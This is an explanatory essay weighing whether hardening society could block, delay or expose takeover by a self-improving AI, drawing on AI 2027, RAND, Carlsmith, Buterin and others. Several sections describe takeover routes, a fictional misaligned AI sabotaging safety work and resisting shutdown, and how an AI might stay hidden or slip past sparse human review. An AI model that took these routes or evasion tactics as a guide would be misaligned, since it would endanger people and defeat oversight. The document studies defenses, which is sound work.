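# Can hardening society stop or slow a rapidly self-improving AI?

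## What hardening means and what the two sides claim

Societal hardening means making the world harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. It includes air filters that stop pathogens, software with fewer exploitable flaws, checks on who buys synthetic DNA, and tools that help people recognize manipulation. Governments and companies already do some of this to protect against criminals, hostile states and natural epidemics. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether it would matter against an AI that has improved itself far beyond human ability and is trying to take control of the world.

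One side holds that no preparation would stop a rapidly self-improving AI, and that people should focus on keeping anyone from building it. The other side holds that the ease of a takeover depends partly on how well defended the world is, and that people can strengthen those defenses in advance. Which side is right affects how governments and donors should divide their money between, for example, clean air in public buildings and research on making AI safe.

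### A takeover story and its vocabulary

Much of the recent argument refers to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which in March 2027 has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. OpenBrain uses these copies for AI research, and by December it has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from biology to lobbying. This rise, which takes about nine months, is an example of a fast takeoff, in which AI improving AI leads from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months.

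The AI in the story is also misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. OpenBrain wanted an honest assistant, but its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the resulting model, Agent-4, has the goals of continuing its research and avoiding shutdown. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway, partly because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

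From there, the AIs gain power mostly through politics and industry. Officials and generals come to rely on Agent-5 because its advice is good, and they give it increasing autonomy. By the end of 2028, the factories it directs produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace in which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them and pursues a compromise between their goals. Consensus-1 has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. Everyone knows that the machines would win a fight, and the institutions that might start one already follow the AI's advice. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. In the scenario's second ending, the committee votes to slow down and humans stay in control. Its authors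 recommend neither ending and invite others to write their own branches.

### Hardening, alignment, containment and restraint

Suppose a misaligned AI tries to order synthetic DNA for a pathogen. Its developers could have prevented this by training it not to have this goal, which is alignment, or by keeping it on a closed system from which it could not send an order, which is containment. If both fail, the DNA company can still refuse the order, and if the AI finds another supplier, filtered air can keep the pathogen from spreading. Refusing the order and filtering the air are both forms of hardening. A government ban on training such an AI would have made all of these measures unnecessary.

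Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, draws nearly the same lines in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He separates control over an AI's motivations from restrictions on its options, and divides the restrictions into local ones, on the AI's own operating environment, and a broader "hardening" of the world. He calls declining to build dangerous systems "capability restraint". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* likewise has one chapter on control and another on societal resilience, which includes incident response. Rules on compute (the chips, data centers and power needed to train and run AI) count as restraint if they keep a company from training a superintelligence, and as hardening if they keep an escaped one from renting servers.

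Hardening differs from alignment and containment in who has to act. Alignment and containment are the developer's job, and one careless developer can undo them for everybody. Hardening does not depend on the developer, but it needs hospitals, utilities, software firms and governments all over the world to do their part. It also works against human attackers, and the term was used in that context earlier. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) listed "hardening" society as a way to limit the misuse of AI by people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary from the effective altruism community, presents this protection against people as the approach's great attraction, but is much less confident that defenders could stop a superintelligence at the point where it tries to do harm. If they could, they would also be safe from a rogue state or a company that had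 an obedient one, and from anyone who stripped the safeguards out of an openly released model.

### Four things that hardening might achieve

The most ambitious aim is to block a takeover outright, so that every attempt fails however capable the AI becomes.

A more modest aim is to raise the takeover threshold, the level of capability an AI needs to take over the world given its defenses at the time. A system that could overwhelm today's hospitals and networks might be too weak to overwhelm better-defended ones, and people could keep studying or using it, or replace it. Carlsmith relies on this idea in *AI for AI safety*, where he describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet capable enough, "given our countermeasures", to disempower humanity. Better countermeasures raise the upper limit of that range.

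Hardening might also delay an attempt that is already under way. If an AI can buy what it needs from a supplier, it may be ready in days, but it will take longer if it must first set up its own laboratory. Finally, hardening might make an attempt visible. Purchases, intrusions and recruited helpers all leave traces, and defenses that force an AI to leave more traces give people more chances to notice the attempt while they can still respond.

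These aims can succeed or fail separately. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools. A safe that can eventually be opened is still worth buying, because the delay gives police time to respond to an alarm. Similarly, hardening could fail to block a takeover and still achieve the other aims. Even if a superintelligence were certain to get through any defense eventually, a weaker AI might not, and the superintelligence might need more than a week or be detected in the attempt.

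Someone who thinks hardening is futile in all four senses therefore needs further premises. One is that in a fast takeoff, an AI might pass the higher threshold only weeks after the lower one, leaving little time to respond. The other is that people would have no effective response, so a warning would be of little use. AI 2027 itself describes a case where people's ability to respond still matters. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it spends the next two years gathering power by means that look lawful. The off switch delays Agent-5 but saves no one, because people don't use the extra time.

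### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for two decades, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they allow that measures such as screening DNA orders worldwide and overhauling internet security could make the world a little more secure. But they argue that hardening the world against even the foreseeable attacks would be the hardest thing humanity has ever done, and that it "almost surely wouldn't work" because a superintelligence would find a way to attack that nobody had blocked. They think the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

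Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning applies most directly to blocking. Their examples of other channels include an AI that founds its own religion and one that buys robots to build a secret laboratory. Both would take time and involve followers or purchases that somebody might notice. They do say that even a massive effort "probably wouldn't help much", which covers more than blocking, but the existence of another channel does not show that it is as fast or as quiet as the closed one.

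Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the opposite side in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but sets that question aside. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are now, although such a world should have cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. Buterin considers disease, hacking and persuasion, and concludes that the attacker isn't certain to win with any of them. He thinks people can change how easily the leading AI could eliminate everyone else.

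Buterin argues that defenses could deter an attack without guaranteeing a clean victory, because a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a strong position. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which relies on making an attack likely to fail rather than on threatening punishment. Buterin says his case depends on three conditions: local authorities that are not all controlled by the leading AI must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone else's defenses at once by hacking, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. By 2029 in the original scenario, Consensus-1 has captured government and media, so the first and third conditions have largely failed before the attack begins, and his reply works only if the earlier years of the story change too.

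Buterin's wider program, defensive acceleration or d/acc, aims to speed up defensive and decentralized technologies relative to offensive ones. He wants to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, because a powerful AI could seize a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He also wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead, since he concedes that defense is unrealistic if somebody does. He sees this program as a supplement to other precautions, and supports alignment research, transparency rules for AI companies and a slower approach to superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

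Buterin and Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, disagree less than the titles suggest. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) grants that careful preparation could foil any particular attack if a rival company with an aligned superintelligence did the preparing. He doubts that such a rival would exist, because he expects power to be too concentrated by then. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two competitors that are only one month behind. This removes the wide lead but leaves open whether any of the competing AIs would be on humanity's side.

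A third position comes from security engineering. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their report for the research organization RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose treating a superintelligence as one more threat model, a precise description of what an attacker can do, and building safeguards on physical and mathematical limits that apply to any attacker. They present this as an untested hypothesis and don't claim it would provide a perfect defense. Their safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions, which is close to the aims set out above. However, their example covers only two people trying to keep a message secret from an AI, a much narrower problem than protecting a society. On its *Planning and Preparedness* page, RAND still asks which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain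 a superintelligent system.

### Two pictures of how an AI would win

People who argue about hardening sometimes have different attackers in mind. Holden Karnofsky describes two in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. The first is the familiar superintelligence, which plans better than any human, manipulates people, breaks into software everywhere and develops weapons that existing armies cannot match. The second is a huge number of AIs that need no superhuman ability. Karnofsky starts from estimates of the computing power needed to train and run the first AI that can do whatever a human can do remotely from a computer. He calculates that the computing power used to train it could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10 percent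 of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply further. If they coordinated against humans, he argues, they could win through numbers and resources.

Hardening can do more in the second picture, because human-level AIs would use methods that human spies, criminals and soldiers also use, so defenders can list those methods and test their protections against them. The copies also depend on hardware. Karnofsky points out that if their intentions became obvious early, humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. He says the AIs would therefore need property of their own, held through human allies or hidden inside a company's normal operations. Making servers harder to obtain in secret, or intrusions easier to detect, would hinder that step. Karnofsky still expects a large population of AIs to find some way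 to protect itself from shutdown, and he thinks that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not help if the AIs sided with one another.

Defenders cannot list weapons that nobody has yet conceived. They would have to rely on threat-agnostic defenses, which work against attacks nobody has identified, such as a filter that stops any airborne particle, or on limits that bind every attacker. Even a good result against the second kind of attacker may not last, because that attacker can turn into the other kind. In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to roughly 15 million researchers working without sleep. Three months later, their work has produced a superintelligence.

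## Is one undefended route enough?

One argument that hardening is futile doesn't depend on how good any particular defense is. A route is one complete way for an AI to take over, such as an engineered pandemic or the capture of a government. The argument has four premises:

1. There are many routes to takeover.
2. The AI chooses among them and needs only one to work.
3. Defenders must therefore close every route.
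4. They will leave at least one open.

If all four are true, the AI takes over through whatever route is left, even if all the others are closed. This is a weakest-link argument.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defends the first premise. He argues that an AI catastrophe could happen in any of several ways, so refuting one takeover story doesn't rule out the others. This is his reply to critics who complained that such stories pile up specific details, any of which could be wrong. He adds that an AI might need only enough skill in one crucial capability, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, rather than superintelligence in every field. He says that how much skill is enough depends on the defenses, so hardening could still help under his version of the premise.

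Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the other premises in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* by closing off routes and looking for what remains. If US regulators made every American DNA company refuse dangerous orders, a laboratory abroad might still fill one for a high enough price. Even if all countries joined in, a blacklist of known viruses would miss new ones, and a clever enough AI might fool a more intelligent check. If the checks held anyway, the AI could still turn to its own religion or a secret laboratory built by robots. They think the most likely route is one that nobody can anticipate today.

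They apply the same reasoning to software. Foreign spies can listen to US officials' calls through weaknesses in the American telephone network that regulators are struggling to fix. Simple AIs could repair many superficial flaws elsewhere. But they argue that an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself.

Of these examples, the foreign laboratory is a gap in coverage that more countries could close by adopting the same rule. Wider adoption wouldn't close a route that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim, as a general principle, that a superintelligence can do harm through any channel that lets it do good. But the supplement doesn't estimate how many routes there are or how likely each defense is to hold, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on both.

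### Counting routes and counting steps

Defenders can be likely to close each route and still be unlikely to close them all. Suppose there are twenty routes, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of closing each one, independently of the others. Their chance of closing all twenty is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. If they have a 99 percent chance with each route, it rises to 82 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of closing them all, they would need about a 99.7 percent chance with each.

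The same multiplication can work against the attacker. Suppose a route has ten steps, such as earning money, renting servers and buying equipment, and each carries a 10 percent chance that somebody discovers the attempt. The AI then completes the route unnoticed only about 35 percent of the time. Security planners call this layering of safeguards defense in depth. *Tactics of Attack and Defense in Physical and Digital Environments*, a paper on asymmetric warfare, concludes that layered defenses cancel much of the advantage an attacker gains from choosing the time, place and method.

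People who study nuclear terrorism have disagreed along similar lines. Kwok recounts an argument, which the political scientist John Mueller takes from Michael Levi, that terrorists would need to complete some twenty steps to detonate a bomb and that failure at any step would end the plot. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, they would succeed 12 percent of the time, and with a 50 percent chance, less than once in a million. Mueller calls the likelihood of a terrorist bomb "vanishingly small", a conclusion that the Belfer Center's *Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* disputes. The investor Warren Buffett, whose companies sell insurance, considered the risk over many years rather than the steps in a single plot. According to an article from NDU Press (2018), he reasoned that if the chance of a successful attack is 10 percent a year and stays there for fifty years, an attack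 is almost certain.

Counting undefended routes is the right way to judge an AI's chances if it can easily find out which route is open, or if it can fail and try another. A burglar who can try every door of a building needs only one to be unlocked. Counting the steps the AI must complete undetected is right if it has to commit to a route before knowing whether it will work, and if being discovered at any point would stop it for good.

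Suppose an AI has twenty routes of ten steps each, with the same 10 percent risk of discovery at every step. If it tries them all at once, it will almost certainly complete at least one unnoticed, provided that discovery on one route doesn't endanger the rest. But if any discovery leads people to the AI itself and they shut it down, it has to get through all 200 steps unnoticed, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. It would then do better to try a single route, which gives it a 35 percent chance. Whether extra routes help the AI therefore depends largely on whether people who discover one attempt can stop the AI altogether.

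Even then, the AI's choice of route matters. If nineteen routes have ten steps and the twentieth has three, the AI will take the short one. With a 10 percent risk of being caught at each step, it will go unnoticed 73 percent of the time. A more capable AI would also be harder to catch at each step. If the risk per step were 1 percent, it would complete a ten-step route unnoticed 90 percent of the time.

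### What it costs to defend every route

The economics paper *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one, and subtracts each side's spending from its payoff. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero even if defense has the advantage at each of them. Sometimes the defender's best choice is to surrender without spending anything.

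Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, put many routes and many steps into one model. Each side divides its forces among a set of targets, and whoever commits more force to a target wins it. The targets form groups, which can stand for routes. The attacker needs to win one group, and the defender must hold them all. In some groups the attacker wins by taking any single target, and a group like that adds its full number of targets, n, to the defender's exposure. In others the attacker has to take every target, and such a group adds only 1/n. The defender's relative strength is then

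α = (value of winning to the defender) / (value of winning to the attacker × total exposure).

The defender's expected payoff is zero if α is below 1. If α is above 1, the attacker's expected payoff is zero, and the attacker sometimes doesn't attack.

Suppose the defender values winning four times as highly as the attacker does. Twenty routes with one barrier each give an exposure of 20 and an α of 0.2, and the defender puts up no defense 80 percent of the time. If each route instead has ten barriers, exposure falls to 2, α rises to 2, and the attacker doesn't attack half the time. Extra barriers help because the attacker has to beat all ten on a route, while the defender can reinforce one at random without revealing which.

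In this model, a large number of routes doesn't make defense hopeless if each route is long. But the outcome also depends on each side's costs. If the AI could produce the same force at a tenth of the cost, α would drop from 2 back to 0.2. The model also assumes that both sides know every target, so it doesn't cover routes that defenders haven't thought of.

### Routes that share steps

The 36 percent figure assumed twenty independent routes. Real routes overlap, because an AI needs many of the same things whichever one it takes. A draft essay by the blogger awestover lays out the steps in four paths to takeover: people willingly hand over power, the AI secretly develops weapons, it invents a technology nobody can defend against, or it takes over a government through politics. An AI that has escaped from its developer needs money, computing power and a way to stay hidden. If it also develops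 weapons, it needs somewhere to make them and probably people to help.

A single defense can therefore obstruct several routes. The essay suggests identity checks on customers who rent AI chips, rewards for anyone who reports a rogue AI, and inspections of AI-run factories for hidden weapons production. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers who proposed safeguards based on physical limits, found a similar overlap when his team studied how an AI might cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things the AI would need: the goal of extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. His team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

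Overlap between routes can greatly improve the defenders' odds. If all twenty routes pass through one shared step, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of blocking that step, they have at least a 95 percent chance of closing every route. If they fail to block it, all twenty may be open, but that is no worse for them than one open route, since the AI needs only one.

How well this answers the weakest-link argument depends on whether all routes share at least one step. Checks on who rents chips won't stop an AI that a government has put in charge of its army, because that AI already has money, hardware and helpers with official approval. Two of awestover's four paths, the willing handover and the political takeover, work largely this way. A superintelligence might also replace human helpers with robots, but doing so adds steps, unless some new technology removes many at once.

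### How much damage an AI would need to do

Some routes that count toward the total might end in disaster without giving the AI control. Vermeer's team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. However, the team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone if the AI also reached isolated communities. The other route to extinction they found plausible was deliberately producing extremely potent greenhouse gases. In each case the AI would face major obstacles.

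Sotala distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which brings control of the world, from a "major strategic advantage", which is the ability to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. If many routes lead only to a major advantage, fewer routes count towards the weakest-link argument.

However, an AI might not have to kill most people to control the rest. Otto Barten, who favors trying to harden society but doubts it will be easy, imagines an AI that kills 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, and then frightens everyone else into submission. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, makes a related objection to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that once an AI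 was in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

This means a defense that kept deaths down to 1 percent could still fail. But the comparison with Rotterdam leaves out some of what coercion requires. German troops were already in the Netherlands and could occupy it. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to bombing in the following year, a larger share of its population than the Dutch lost in Rotterdam, and did not surrender. An AI that issued a threat would have to convince people that it could strike again and that obeying would spare them. It would also give up secrecy and then have to survive while governments looked for the machines it ran on. Coercion as Barten describes it would therefore require less destruction, but the AI would also have to withstand an open fight.

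### Why one lax country can undo a defense

The laboratory abroad in Yudkowsky and Soares's example raises the question of how many countries have to cooperate. Economists study this as a problem of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways individual contributions can combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains them with city walls. Protection depends on total effort if a wall's strength comes from everyone's combined work, on the weakest link if attackers can climb over the lowest section, and on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest counts.

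If nine countries protect themselves at level 9 on some scale and a tenth at level 2, the average is 8.3, but the lowest level, or weakest link, is 2 and the highest, or best shot, is 9. Screening DNA orders is a weakest-link good if the tenth country's companies ship abroad, because a buyer refused everywhere else can order there. Inventing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, since one successful laboratory can supply the world. Filters in a hospital protect that hospital whatever other countries do.

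Varian also shows why weakest-link protection tends to settle at a low level. A participant who values safety at v and pays c for each unit of effort x₁ receives v × P(min(x₁, x₂)) − c × x₁, where x₂ is the other participant's effort and P is the chance that the defense holds. Once x₁ exceeds x₂, further effort costs money but adds no protection. At best, protection reaches the level chosen by the participant whose benefit from safety is smallest relative to its cost. As more participants join, one of them is more likely to face very high costs, so the system becomes less reliable.

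Free riding is a smaller problem when everyone's protection depends on the weakest defense, because nobody can rely on others to make up for a low contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found it lowest in weakest-link games, where the smallest contribution sets the outcome for everyone, and highest in best-shot games, where the largest does, as the theory predicts. The greater danger is a country that can't afford the defense or sees little reason to have it. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods*, find that lowering even one participant's costs benefits all of them. Rich countries might therefore gain more by paying for screening in a poor country than by tightening their own.

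A subsidy would do less to stop a laboratory that knows the risk and sells anyway because the price is high. For weakest-link cases, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which anyone who falls below a set standard of care pays for the damage. Such a rule needs a court with power over everyone involved, and no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. Countries that screen would have to act beforehand, for example by refusing to sell laboratory equipment to countries that don't.

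## Can anyone prepare for technologies not yet invented?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would use a route nobody had listed, in which case closing every known route would not be enough. It could invent weapons and methods that no human has imagined, leaving people prepared for the wrong attacks. Barten compares the worst case to a war between medieval knights and an enemy with nuclear weapons, where restricting access to horses and swords would not help the knights. He adds that so large a mismatch is far from certain.

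A smaller lead might be enough. Another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, argues that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans. It also argues that groups of people have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning.

### Plans nobody could think of and plans nobody could recognize

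In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways an AI's plan might be superhuman. Humans might be unable to come up with the plan themselves, or unable to recognize it as dangerous while the AI carries it out.

People can notice an AI's plan under way without having foreseen it. Suppose an AI writes a kind of malware that no expert had thought possible. The operators of a power grid would still see their machines failing and could disconnect them. Agent-5's rise in AI 2027 is the reverse case. Human writers thought of it, but the officials in the story see only good advice and don't realize that they are losing control.

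The second property is worse for defenders because it takes away their chance to respond. Carlsmith points out that recognizing an attack under way is much easier than finding and closing every opening beforehand. A prison guard can notice a prisoner on the wall without having predicted how he would escape. But if the guard can't tell an escape from maintenance work, he won't raise the alarm, and it won't help that the walls delay the prisoner by an hour.

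Recognizing attacks also isn't enough if checks are too rare or too slow. Suppose reviewers examine a random tenth of an AI's actions. If the AI needs five harmful actions to succeed, there is a 59 percent chance that reviewers examine none of them. If it needs fifty, the chance is about half a percent. The AI might also carry out all its harmful actions within minutes, before anyone has read the first report. Carlsmith considers these problems less fundamental, because fast AI reviewers with enough computing power could check far more than people can.

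He doubts that humans could anticipate or recognize a superintelligence's plans without help from trustworthy, superhuman AIs. He thinks hardening the world against a superintelligence would very plausibly take superhuman ability too, unless the offense-defense balance strongly favors the defender. That balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defense.

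### Limits that bind any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, the RAND researchers who treat superintelligence as a threat model, look for defenses with that kind of advantage. Security engineers start from primitives, basic building blocks such as a cipher or a metal shield, whose strength comes from mathematics or physics. Protocols combine the primitives, and practices keep the result usable in the real world. If a primitive depends on a limit that no intelligence can exceed, defenders don't have to guess what the attacker will invent. Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider limits from computational complexity, information theory and the physical world.

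Computational complexity concerns how many steps solving a problem takes. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that computational hardness is a sounder basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

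A superintelligence would look for a shortcut, though. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory mainly describes general methods, which must solve every instance of a problem as the instances grow larger. A particular instance may have some regularity that makes it easy. Mathematicians also haven't proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no shortcut. Experts had studied SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, for years before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core, and SIKE's designers then advised people not to use it.

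Information theory sets a stricter limit. If an intercepted message contains no information about its contents, no amount of reasoning will extract any.

Physical limits include the speed of light and the precision of measurement. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, where small differences grow quickly, uncertainty at the scale of atoms eventually makes large-scale motion unpredictable. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that beyond a certain point, there is too much uncertainty for more computing power to improve a forecast. An AI planning a takeover would therefore have to act without knowing exactly how events would unfold.

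A physical limit protects people only if an attack would have to exceed it. The speed of light, for example, doesn't protect anyone from missiles, because missiles can do their damage at far lower speeds.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater test their idea with a thought experiment. Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan is trying to read it. At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. As AIvan becomes more powerful, they add Faraday shielding, which blocks electromagnetic signals, and then post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and they rely on a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

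Suppose Alice and Bob number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. Alice wants to send WAIT, and her random key is DRUJ. She adds the two letter by letter, starting again at 0 after 25, and gets ZRCC. Bob subtracts the same key and reads WAIT. If AIvan intercepts ZRCC and tries the key DRUJ, it will also get WAIT. But the key UGYY gives FLEE, and every other four-letter combination has its own key that gives it. Since all the keys were equally likely, AIvan can't tell which result is right.

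The same holds for a message of any length n. For each possible message m, exactly one of the 26ⁿ keys produces the intercepted text c, so P(c | m) = 1/26ⁿ whatever the message is. By Bayes' rule it follows that

P(m | c) = P(m).

AIvan learns nothing about Alice's message from the encrypted text except its length. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. The proof holds regardless of the attacker's intelligence or computing power, so even new physics would not help AIvan work out the message from the text.

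Even with the pad, AIvan can see when Alice writes and how much. It can block the message, and if it guesses part of the contents, it may be able to alter them, because the pad has no check against tampering. Alice and Bob also have to exchange in advance as much key as they will ever need, and keep both copies safe.

Humans are another weak point. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call them "side channels", ways to get around a protocol without breaking its mathematics. They argue that persuasion might fail and might expose AIvan, and they recommend requiring several people to approve sensitive actions.

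A larger difficulty is that most of society can't be sealed off the way a message can be. Hospitals have to admit strangers, and power companies have to install parts and software that others made. Secrecy is also unusual in that it can be mathematically proven, and there is no comparable proof that a water supply is safe.

### Barten's objections

Barten, responding to the full RAND report, rejects its suggestion that many existing safeguards against people might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. He objects that the safeguards the report finds promising have already failed against people. One is the air gap, which means keeping a computer off all outside networks. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant even though their control systems had no internet connection. Barten adds that manipulating people can defeat both Faraday cages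 and cryptography, and that an AI may need very little bandwidth.

None of these failures contradicts a theorem or a law of physics. They occurred in what Vermeer and Heitzenrater call practices, the everyday arrangements around the primitive. This only partly defends the RAND proposal, because an attacker can target the practices.

Barten's other main objection is about time. The report says engineers must evaluate a system's security repeatedly and thoroughly. He thinks this might take years, which is too long for a fast or even a medium takeoff. In AI 2027, only three months separate Agent-4 from superintelligence.

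The objection is weaker for a one-time pad than for most other safeguards. Shannon's proof still holds when AI improves, though engineers do have to re-examine the staff who handle the keys, and any cipher that depends on there being no shortcut. Carlsmith explains that testing is also difficult, because the testers would need abilities similar to the attacker's and might still miss something. He suggests testing a five-step escape one step at a time, so that an AI that succeeds at any step doesn't get out. RAND itself says that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes, which fits Barten's concern about waiting.

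He also gives an example of an attack that secrecy wouldn't help against, in which an AI colonizes a nearby region of space and directs a large object at Earth. Even so, he doesn't think anyone can show that RAND's approach fails against every kind of attack.

### Defenses that don't need a list

A list-based defense recognizes attacks that somebody has already described, as when antivirus software compares files with known malware or a DNA company compares orders with known pathogens. A threat-agnostic defense interferes with a step that many different attacks require. Air filters and respirators do this for airborne pathogens, which must reach people's lungs whatever their genes are. A hospital with offline copies of its records can restore them after an attack by any malware that didn't reach the copies.

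Threat-agnostic defenses still depend on assumptions about how the harm arrives. An air filter doesn't protect against poisoned water, and a superintelligence that knew about the filters could poison the water instead. These defenses are therefore most useful where many kinds of attack share a step that is hard for the attacker to avoid. Until it runs out, stored food helps against any attack that interrupts the food supply, whether through hacked trucks or a crop disease.

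*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants responded to a "robot insurgency". They stressed that societies have to build their abilities before such a crisis. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all of which could help against an attack nobody had foreseen. The exercises showed what participants wanted to have ready, but did not test whether it would work against a real superintelligence.

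Detection depends more on having a list of what to look for. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control. Analysts who look only for the warning signs they already know will miss a plan that produces different ones. They could also watch for broader changes, such as unexplained power use or large orders from companies with no obvious customers, but they would then have to investigate many innocent cases.

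### How much of an invention is thinking?

A superintelligence can't attack with a new weapon until it has built it. Suppose an invention normally takes 18 months of thinking and 6 months of experiments and production. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in about 13 hours, but the project still takes roughly six months. To go faster, it would have to replace experiments with simulations, run many experiments at once, or speed up production. If it cut the time for physical work by two-thirds, the project would take two months.

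Simulation can replace a lot of laboratory work where people already understand the underlying processes or have plenty of data. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of many proteins that biologists once spent months or years determining. But its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures from earlier experiments. An AI working on something entirely new might have no such data to learn from.

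An AI could, however, choose technologies whose behavior is easy to calculate. Chaos limits weather forecasts much more than it limits the design of a bridge. An AI could also learn more from each experiment than human scientists do, and so need fewer experiments. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, leave open whether such frictions will be negligible or substantial.

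A new technology still has to be produced, even when calculation makes testing it unnecessary. American physicists were so confident in their uranium bomb that they did not test one before Hiroshima. Producing the uranium still took years, tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and more than 13,000 tonnes of silver borrowed from the US Treasury for electrical equipment. A project of that size leaves many traces, although these did not warn Japan.

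An AI that had to build its first factory in secret would face similar problems, and its purchases and electricity use might expose it. But one that already ran factories with official approval could hide a weapons program among its normal orders, as Agent-5 might have done with its million robots a month. The need for physical production does little to slow attacks by software or persuasion. A new idea for such an attack may require only servers and an internet connection, and the AI could use it within hours.

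## What offense-defense theory and history can show

Carlsmith allows that people might harden the world without superhuman help if the offense-defense balance strongly favored the defender. Military scholars have tried to measure that balance for decades, mainly to explain when states go to war. Historians have studied many wars in which one side had much better weapons. Their work offers some evidence on when a weaker defender can hold out, though neither group was thinking of a superintelligence.

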